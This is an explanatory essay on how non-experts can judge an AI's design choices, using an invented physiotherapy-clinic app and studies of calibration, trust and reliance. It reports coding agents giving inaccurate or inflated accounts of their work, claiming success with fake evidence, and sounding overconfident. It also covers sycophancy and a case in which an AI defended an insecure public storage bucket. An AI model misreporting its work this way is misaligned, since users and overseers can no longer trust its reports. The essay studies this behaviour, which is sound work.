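# Judging an AI's design decisions without expertise in the field

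## What an AI's design decision is and what it means to trust it correctly

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude design software, research studies, products and business plans. Each design involves many choices, and the model usually makes most of them without consulting the user. A *design decision* is a choice among workable alternatives that shapes the finished thing. People judge it by how well it serves its purpose within limits such as a budget, a deadline or a law. Many users are *non-experts*, who lack the knowledge to judge the design directly. A surgeon who asks for a database is a non-expert, despite her skill in medicine. Non-experts still have to decide which of the model's choices to accept.

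Most of the direct evidence on this problem comes from software and from experiments in which people judge a model's answers to test questions. Claims about design in general extend those results to cases that researchers have hardly measured.

In software the usual tool is a *coding agent*, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes programs from instructions in ordinary language. *Vibe coding* means building software by describing it to a coding agent and judging the result mainly by whether it runs. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) contrast this with older AI-assisted programming, in which a developer still designs the system and reviews the code. They collected 9,041 applications that agents had written almost entirely. The median one had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, with about eight days between its first and last saved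 changes. Most of the 200 live applications they audited had security flaws, but a shopkeeper or a clinic owner will not read 8,254 lines of code and could not judge them if she did.

### Factual questions and design questions

A user with no legal training can find the year parliament passed a law within minutes, because the question has one right answer and it is in the official record. The question of how a clinic should store its patient records has several right answers. The clinic could subscribe to a commercial records system, keep a database on a rented server, or run one on a machine in the back office with copies elsewhere. The best choice depends on the clinic's budget, how many people need the records at once, and which rules govern health data in that country.

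Part of that information never reaches the model. The owner may forget to mention that two receptionists share one login, and she can't mention things she has never heard of. An *unstated requirement* is one that a sound design must meet but that the user did not know to ask for. Deng and colleagues' study includes the example of hashing, which means scrambling passwords before storing them so that a thief who copies the list cannot read them directly. An app that skips this step can look and behave exactly like one that includes it.

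Design errors also often come to light later than factual ones. *Outcome feedback* is information from outside the conversation about whether the advice was right. A user who asks for the date of a law can get it at once. A storage design can work for months and then fail when a disk breaks, after the owner has put thousands of records into it. The distinction isn't sharp, because some design choices show their faults in the first minute, and most designs rest partly on plain facts, such as a supplier's price, that the user can look up.

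### The reasons behind a decision

A *design rationale* is the set of reasons for a design decision, including the alternatives the designer rejected and the trade-offs the designer accepted. Zhou, Li and colleagues point out in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) that the term has no standard definition. They treat a rationale as a set of arguments about one decision, each from a single angle such as an advantage, a disadvantage or a trade-off. *What is Design Rationale?*, a page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, describes it more broadly, including the justification and the argument that led to the choice.

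Much of this thinking comes from software architecture, the planning of a system's overall structure. *Uncovering Architectural Design Decisions* (2017) uses a definition by Jansen and colleagues in which a decision includes the change to the system, the rules and further requirements that come with the change, and the key element, the reasons for it. *One Size Fits All?* (2026), a comparison of templates for recording such decisions, adds that each decision has a scope, a cost and risks, and that one decision may constrain, enable or override another. A user who approves a design item by item can therefore accept choices that each seem reasonable but do not work together.

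Even professionals do not write complete rationales. Listing every alternative is impractical in software because too many solutions are possible, according to *What rationales drive architectural decisions?* (2023). So a missing alternative is weak evidence of a bad decision. It is more useful to check whether the rationale includes the serious alternatives and the drawbacks of each.

Language models produce rationales easily. Zhou and colleagues had five older models write rationales for the decisions in 100 real software problems, and compared them with the reasons human experts had given. The models reproduced between 63% and 72% of the experts' arguments and added many more. About two thirds of the additions were helpful, and between 1.6% and 3.2% were potentially misleading. Newer models probably do better. But the potentially misleading arguments were mixed in with many good ones,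 and a reader without the expertise has no obvious way to tell them apart.

### An invented example

The owner of a small physiotherapy clinic wants an app in which patients can book appointments and read their own treatment notes. (The clinic and the app are both invented.) She knows joints and muscles, she runs a business, and she has never written a program. She describes what she wants to a coding agent. By the evening the app runs, and the agent reports four of the choices it has made:

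- (a) The page layout. The calendar stands at the top of the first page, with a large booking button under it and the clinic's phone number at the bottom.
- (b) The protection of patient records. The records sit on a server, a rented computer that is always online. The app's pages run in the browser, the program on a patient's phone or laptop that displays websites. Before a page shows a record, code in the browser checks that the visitor has logged in and that the record belongs to that visitor. Only these checks in the browser protect the records.
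- (c) The backups. Every night the app copies the whole patient database into a file and writes the file into the project folder, which also holds the app's program code.
- (d) The reminders. The day before an appointment, an outside company sends the patient a text message and charges the clinic a small fee for it.

The AI gives a one-sentence reason for each item: the layout is clear and easy to use, patient records are secure, backups run automatically, and text reminders cut missed appointments. All four sentences are equally confident in tone, and none mentions an alternative or a drawback. Some of the choices are sound and some are not, but the owner can't tell which from the wording. A *two-sided explanation*, which gives arguments both for and against the model's own answer, would at least have shown the owner what there was to argue about.

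### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is the user's belief that the model's advice is sound. *Reliance* is acting on the advice, whether or not the user believes it is sound. The standard account of this difference, and of what it means for trust to be calibrated, is John Lee and Katrina See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which builds on work by Muir and by Lee and Moray in the 1980s and 1990s. Its examples come from aircraft, ships and factories. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

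Lee and See define trust a little more broadly, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences whether someone relies on a system but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves.

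People also rely on advice they do not trust. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Across the experiments, ratings and behaviour mostly moved together, but when they differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive than the behaviour. The clinic owner could easily do the same as those participants. She may have a bad feeling about the backups, but the app opens on Monday and she has nobody to ask, so she leaves the backups where they are.

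Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their use of ChatGPT. About a tenth described adjusting their trust to the situation, and one reported full trust where an error would do no harm and 70 to 80% trust where the answer had to be correct. Taken literally, this respondent's approach is a mistake, because higher stakes don't make an answer less likely to be right unless the important questions are also harder, which may often be so. Reliance should change with the stakes. The same 80% belief can justify accepting a page layout at once and having the record protection checked before accepting it.

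For some decisions, it may be sensible not to rely on an AI at all. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) discusses people who ask models about their health but know too little medicine to verify the answers reliably. For them, the decision that matters may be whether to ask a model a given question in the first place. Similarly, a clinic owner could buy an established system for her patients' records instead of having an agent design one.

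### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely confidence, stated or felt, matches how often the judgement is right. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell sound advice from unsound advice in each case, which a well-calibrated user can still lack.

Suppose a coding agent makes ten recommendations, of which eight are sound. A user who is 80% sure of each one is calibrated, but she has no idea which two are bad. If she accepts all ten, she accepts both bad ones, and if she rejects all ten, she loses the eight good ones. If she can have only two checked, she must pick them at random, which gives her a 1 in 45 chance of catching both bad ones and a 28 in 45 chance of catching neither.

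A second user is 90% sure of each of the eight sound recommendations and 40% sure of each of the two bad ones. Her average confidence is also 80%. At each confidence level, she is worse calibrated than the first user, because all the recommendations she rated at 90% are sound and none of those she rated at 40% are. But if she sends the two she doubts most for checking, they will be the two bad ones. For someone who can check only a few recommendations, discrimination is far more useful than calibration.

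*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point about models. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't separate its errors from its correct answers. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first user above scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores 1, which is perfect. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of questions wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. It could reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but only by discarding 52% of its correct answers as well.

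*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both properties in users. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They did not see the probability that the model internally assigned to that answer. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's internal probabilities on how well each matched the real accuracy and how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and more certain wording raised their confidence. The study used multiple-choice and trivia questions, where the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong. To produce a comparable score for design decisions, experts would first have to agree on which designs are sound.

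Lee and See describe a concept close to discrimination, which they call resolution. It is the degree to which a person's trust rises and falls with what the system can actually do. They add functional specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole. An owner with high specificity might trust the agent on page layouts and withhold judgement on security, while an owner with low specificity applies one overall feeling about the agent to all four items on the list. That feeling may have little to do with the quality of the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may put high trust in a system that agrees with them without assessing its advice.

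The whole framework calls for caution here because the owner has no track record to learn from. An autopilot or a factory controller does similar work again and again, so its operators can learn from how it has performed, but the coding agent may choose how to protect this clinic's records only once.

### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Automation researchers used older terms for much the same failures, misuse and disuse, which Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley. Unless a user gets better at telling right advice from wrong, she can only reduce one error by increasing the other. If the owner becomes more sceptical of everything the agent proposes, she will reject more bad advice but also more good advice.

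Researchers have counted both errors in question-answering. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. These rates are low, but we can infer little about the clinic from them. The second rate applies only to people who started with a correct answer, and common measures of reliance also require an initial answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them: how often people switch from their initial answer to the AI's, and how far they move towards it. The owner had no initial answer of her own about how to protect patient records and has only the agent's.

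The two errors also differ in the harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) concerns community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped. A worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. By this argument, overreliance is the error to guard against first. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) counters that underreliance can do as much harm and that researchers have studied it less.

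The harm from wrongly trusting or rejecting an AI's decision depends largely on what the user falls back on. The health worker has a good alternative to the chatbot, but a clinic owner who rejects a sound backup plan and then makes no backups may lose every record she holds when a disk fails. The harm also varies with the decision. If she accepts a poor page layout from the agent, patients grumble and she changes it the following week, whereas poor protection of the records harms patients who had no part in the choice, and she cannot make a medical history private again once strangers have read it.

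## How much a model's confident tone tells you

The coding agent described all four of its choices for the physiotherapy clinic in the same confident tone. The owner can take that tone as evidence of a good choice only if the agent is more likely to use it for a good choice than for a bad one.

The owner may learn little from a confident tone, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound, and it states 95% of the sound ones and 85% of the unsound ones without hedging. It then makes 76 sound and 17 unsound recommendations in a confident tone, so the chance that a confidently worded one is sound is 76 in 93, or about 82%. This is only slightly higher than the 80% the owner could have estimated before reading the recommendation.

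The agent hedges the other seven, of which four are sound and three are not, so a hedge lowers the chance of soundness to about 57%. A hedge is more informative than a confident tone because hedges are three times as common among unsound recommendations as among sound ones, while a confident tone is almost equally common in both. But hedges are rare, so an owner who checked only the hedged recommendations would catch just three of the 20 unsound ones.

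### Why models sound sure

In *pretraining*, the first of two main stages in building a language model, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Much of that writing, such as the commands in a software manual or the formulas in a textbook, gives conclusions without the doubts the author had along the way. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from such text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. If a user asks the model how sure it is, its answer is also generated text.

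Pretraining also produces false statements that look just like true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, shows mathematically why a well-trained model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates even though they had told it to answer only if it knew.

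After pretraining, the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers match its accuracy fairly well, at least when it answers directly, so in this sense it is not especially overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this even in small models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several families of models on 22,267 factual queries, and the pretrained versions made between 38 and 104 errors with high confidence.

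The second stage, *post-training*, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters like confident answers, the assistant learns to give them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models by adding expressions of uncertainty to answers. All of them scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy in picking it by an average of 22.6%.

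Post-training can greatly worsen a model's calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* found that it multiplied the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 15.5 in the models studied. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, a fairly small open model, the gap rose from 0.017 to 0.264, and post-trained models gave probabilities of 95% or more to invented answers. The largest commercial models may behave differently. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training also reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions.

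The third cause is the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so it should always guess. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix problems in real software. Such tests also give no credit for asking for clarification, which the clinic owner needs an agent to do when it doesn't know which health-data rules apply to her.

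Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers penalise wrong answers and state how sure a model should be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose nine. A model with a 95% chance of being right would gain half a point on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance would lose three points.

I think this argument explains guessing better than it explains tone.

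A model could label its guess as a guess, and a test that marks only the final answer wouldn't penalise the label. The raters' preference for directness more likely explains why the label is missing. The theory also leaves out errors that depend on facts outside the conversation, which include many unstated requirements.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

Models' answers rarely include a statement of confidence unless someone asks for one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) is an early study of this pattern and its effect on users. To measure confidence wording in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had to prompt three models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" with each answer to a multiple-choice question. When GPT-4o used its strongest wording, it was wrong about 15% of the time across five languages,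 and 11% of the time in English. Two Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time with their strongest wording, and were no more accurate than when they used weak wording.

Those models date from 2024, but the problem has persisted in newer ones. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most leading models, including GPT-5, conveyed their confidence poorly through wording. Carefully designed prompts improved the results considerably, so models can convey their confidence better than they do by default.

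A stated probability can tell you more than a confident tone. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time gives an expected score of 0.1875.

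Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but newer models did not always beat older ones. A user therefore can't assume a stated 90% means the same thing from two models, even if they come from the same company. Every question had a single right answer, so a user also can't conclude from good scores here that a model can put a sensible probability on a storage design.

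### Agents' judgements of their own work

Coding agents do longer tasks that are closer to design, and they judge that work badly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. They asked a fresh agent running on the same model to estimate the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. AUROC measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

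| Model | Actual success | Predicted success, after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were far too optimistic. Reading the finished code seemed to make their estimates slightly less informative, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Before starting one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as getting the exact name of a setting right. After reading plausible code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. The researchers suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. A clinic owner looking at a working app could be misled in the same way.

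Falling confidence was also an unreliable sign of failure in this study. The researchers asked GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for confidence estimates as they worked. The estimates usually fell during a task, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found somewhat more favorable results. Every model they tested overestimated its success on short programming tasks, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, the models kept predicting success more than half the time. Their decisions to accept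 tasks were roughly rational given those predictions, so the problem was their overconfidence.

Training can improve a model's confidence reports. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of a text game or a simulated shopping task, and rewarded it when that confidence matched the final outcome. AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of the gain came from simple cues such as how far the task had run, but some remained after Hathidara removed the influence of those cues. This fits the explanation above that ordinary training does little to reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately.

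Most users never ask for a probability and instead read the agent's final report. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) measured how well that report indicates success. They gave nine recent models chains of large programming tasks, in which each step built on the agent's earlier code. The agent reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed the researchers' checks and in 52% of those that failed. Overall, 65% of steps failed, compared with 57% of the steps that had an unqualified report of completion.

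This repeats the calculation for the clinic's hedges with real figures. A confident report is somewhat informative, more so than in the invented example, but overall a user who relied on it would still be wrong more often than right. The models differ widely. Steps that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete failed 26% of the time, against 43% for all its steps, while for Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%. The failure rates themselves don't apply to the clinic, because these jobs were harder than a booking app and a step failed if it failed a single check.

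Studies of other agents also found false claims of success. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents declared the task finished in at least 99% of runs on altered websites, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. One agent submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of their failed runs.

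An agent's admission of a problem seems to deserve more trust than its assurance that there is none. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked agents' reports on software they had built against the records of their work. The sample was small, but the records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

### Reasons composed after the choice

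Suppose the clinic owner asks the agent why it chose text messages for the reminders. The agent then writes reasons that fit the conversation so far, which already includes the choice. It has no complete record of the computation that led to the choice, and nothing ensures that its reasons match that computation. The agent may have chosen text messages because many similar apps in its training data use them, and then explained that they cut missed appointments. Some models write out their reasoning before they choose, and this text can influence the choice, but it may still leave out something that mattered.

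A model can explain a choice it did not make as easily as one it did. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had models write rationales for other people's decisions. A model's confidence in an explanation is also a poor guide to the explanation's quality. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, whether the explanations were good or bad.

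A reason that an agent composes after making a decision can still be a good one. If the reason is that text reminders cut missed appointments, the owner can look for evidence of this without knowing how the agent arrived at the idea. But a claim about the agent's own work, such as that it compared three suppliers or tested the backups, is useful only if the agent did that work.

Coding agents' claims about their own work are often unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. Claims that went beyond the records may still be true, so the share of reports containing a false claim could be lower. In a separate set of cases where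 users had objected and the agents had admitted a problem, most of the faulty claims overstated success. Others misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that did not apply, or gave a wrong technical explanation.

### When the user pushes back

An obvious response to a doubtful recommendation is to object and see what happens. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, gives an example in an undated account of its own work. A non-programmer in its marketing department had used Gemini, Replit AI and Claude AI to build a prototype for assembling videos, and the company asked a specialist team to prepare it for use by its 10,000 employees.

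During this work, the AI recommended making a storage bucket, an online container for files, public. This could have exposed unreleased brand material and audience data to anyone on the internet. When the team challenged the AI, it defended the recommendation by saying that every company does it. It offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. Thoughtworks does not say which of the three tools was responsible.

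The model's defence that every company makes its buckets public was poor because, even if true, it would not make the practice safe. The original recommendation had also left out the most important alternative. The team got the right result because it already knew that the files should not be public and refused to give in. A non-expert asking the same question might have found that defence reassuring.

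Simply refusing until the model changes its mind is a poor way to judge a design, because models also show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model would drop a sound design under pressure as readily as a bad one. The raters are probably the cause here too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that people tend to endorse answers that match their own views, so reward models learn to reward agreement. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), training on human preferences can lead models to adjust their confidence towards the user's beliefs.

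Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 of an agent's 100 recommendations are sound, and that when the owner firmly objects, the agent abandons 80% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. If she objects to all 100, it abandons 64 sound recommendations and 18 unsound ones. An abandoned recommendation then has a 78% chance of being sound, barely lower than the 80% before she objected. One that the agent defends has an 89% chance, so it could still be a bad choice. Nobody has measured these rates for design decisions, and they probably vary a lot between models and between ways of objecting.

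*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. A model may therefore defend a design partly because the conversation presents the design as its own, which is a poor reason to hold firm.

When a user objects, the information a model adds in its reply is more useful than whether it gives way or holds firm. One user in the study by Yang and colleagues reported that a database was missing some of its tables. The agent changed the code and said that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server, saw the same errors and objected. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code was discarding every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. Someone can confirm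 that specific fault by reading the code or running it again, whereas an apology and a new design would have given the user nothing to check.

Yang and colleagues collected cases like this by looking for objections that agents had conceded, so the cases do not show how often an admission is correct. For 56 of the 395 disputed claims, the records were not enough to establish what had really happened, even though the agent had conceded.

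### Many decisions at once

The agent told the clinic owner about four choices, but an app contains many more. Suppose twelve of them matter, each is 95% likely to be sound, and they are independent, meaning that a fault in one doesn't change the chance of a fault in another. The chance that all twelve are sound is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. The owner could therefore be right to feel confident about each decision and still face about a 46% chance that at least one is faulty.

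Real decisions are rarely independent. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a pass and 14% of those that followed a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57% of its steps. If the steps had been independent, it would have completed a typical eight-step task about 1% of the time, but it completed 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. Some tasks were harder than others, and most checks retested earlier work, so one fault could fail several steps.

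When faults cluster like this, simple multiplication underestimates the chance that the whole design is sound. That chance would be 95% if the twelve decisions were always either all sound or all faulty, but only 40% if no design ever had more than one fault. Clustering also changes what the owner should do when she finds a fault, because it makes the agent's other decisions more doubtful, however confidently the agent described them.

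## How confident advice changes a user's own certainty

The clinic owner had no opinion about how to protect patient records until the coding agent described its choices. Having read that the records are secure, she now has an opinion and may hold it firmly, even though she has learned only what the agent wrote. Several experiments have measured this rise in certainty, but their participants solved puzzles, answered exam and trivia questions or guessed strangers' incomes. None were asked to judge a design, so the results apply to the clinic only by analogy.

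### How people judge confident people

People also take each other's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) tested this in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* with two imaginary financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One gave more extreme probabilities than his results justified. Participants tended to prefer him to the more moderate adviser and to think he knew more. Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*, a rule of thumb that more confident people know more.

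Confidence is some evidence of accuracy among people with a reputation to protect, because a plumber who is sure of everything and often wrong loses customers. People also revise their judgement of a confident adviser, but only if they discover the adviser's mistakes. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people assess witnesses in an imaginary trial. Confident witnesses seemed more credible at first, but an error did more damage to a witness who had been sure of the mistaken detail than to one who had been unsure. Afterwards, the less confident witness could seem more credible.

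People misjudge their own understanding as well. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step explanation of how each one works. Their ratings dropped after they tried. Rozenblit and Keil call this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found it stronger for devices than for facts or procedures, and they suspected that people mistake what they can see of a working device for what they know about it.

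The owner of a running app can easily make the same mistake. She can watch an appointment appear in the calendar and follow every sentence of the agent's explanation of the backups, yet be unable to say what would happen to the records if the server broke. Trying to explain it aloud would probably lower her confidence in her own understanding, as it did for people who tried to explain zips.

### Longer explanations make people surer

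Steyvers and colleagues used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In the first experiment, 122 people estimated the models' accuracy from their default explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, these estimates were mostly too high, and many were close to certainty.

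Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.6 for all three models, where chance is 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed hardly any of it to readers.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words, which gave the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants were more confident after a short explanation than after the nine words, and most confident after a long one. The models generated their answers before the explanations, so the extra words couldn't have made the answers more accurate. Longer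 explanations also didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, a difference that may be chance.

A coding agent's description of a design can run to several pages. Some of that length may be useful, since a rationale that lists the serious alternatives and their drawbacks has to be longer than one that doesn't. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgement of when to delegate, provided they showed how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. An explanation that also gives the case against a design might do something similar. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the added words mostly elaborated on an answer the model had already picked, and a reader without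 the expertise can't easily tell that kind of length from the useful kind.

### Right advice, wrong advice and confidence

Researchers need to control when advice is wrong to see how it affects the user's own answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

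The first study had 359 participants, who each solved seven puzzles in a university laboratory. A third of them worked alone. The others had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short justification. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chat window got 71.0% right when the model's advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14.3 (given as 15 in the paper's summary).

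Those averages include people who never opened the chat, and participants opened it on only about half of the puzzles. In the second study, with no time limit, people who used the chat for at least two puzzles got 80% right when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong, while accuracy without the chat was 47%. Their accuracy depended heavily on the model's, though they had chosen to use it and so may have differed from the other participants.

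Shaw and Nave give two easily confused figures for how often people accepted wrong advice. The 79.8% figure comes from the first study alone, while the 73.2% figure pools all three studies, including versions with a time limit or with payment and feedback. Both count only the puzzles for which the participant opened the chat. In the first study, participants followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was available.

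Even 42% is too high an estimate of the model's influence. The wrong advice was always the tempting answer, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" the model would have made the same mistake without it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave interpret the acceptances as *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their main measure can't distinguish people who didn't think from people who read the justification, thought about it and found it convincing, though the clinic owner would have the same bad backups in either case.

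After the puzzles, participants with access to the model rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0%, against 65.3% for those without it. Since right and wrong advice were about equally common, the group with the model got roughly 51% of the puzzles right. Access to the model thus raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by nearly 12. People who happened to receive more wrong advice were not reliably less confident than people who received less.

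In the third study, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. The ratings averaged about the same whether the advice had been right or wrong, but answers given with 10 points more confidence had 22% higher odds of being right. A user's certainty after reading advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

### Certainty that outlasts the advice

Working with a confident model may also change how sure people are of their own judgements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to guess from eight facts, such as age, occupation and working hours, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 cases alone, 40 alongside an AI and 40 alone again. They always stated their confidence in their own guess before seeing anything from the AI. The AI was a conventional statistical classifier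 that displayed only a prediction and its confidence as a percentage. It was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so overall it was about as confident as it should have been.

In the second stage, participants' confidence in their own guesses moved towards the AI's. Many who had been less confident than the AI became surer, and some who had been more confident became less sure. The shifts were modest, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation with the AI, and part of the change remained in the third stage without it, at about 0.3. Participants' accuracy averaged 64% and did not change significantly between stages, so better performance doesn't explain the change in confidence. Practice may account for some of the effect, because no group worked through all three stages without an AI.

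In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more confident participants had been slightly more accurate, but that relationship disappeared once they had worked with the AI. Among the participants who used the AI as an adviser, the worse a person's calibration was, the more often they stuck to a wrong guess when the AI was right. Extra self-confidence can therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

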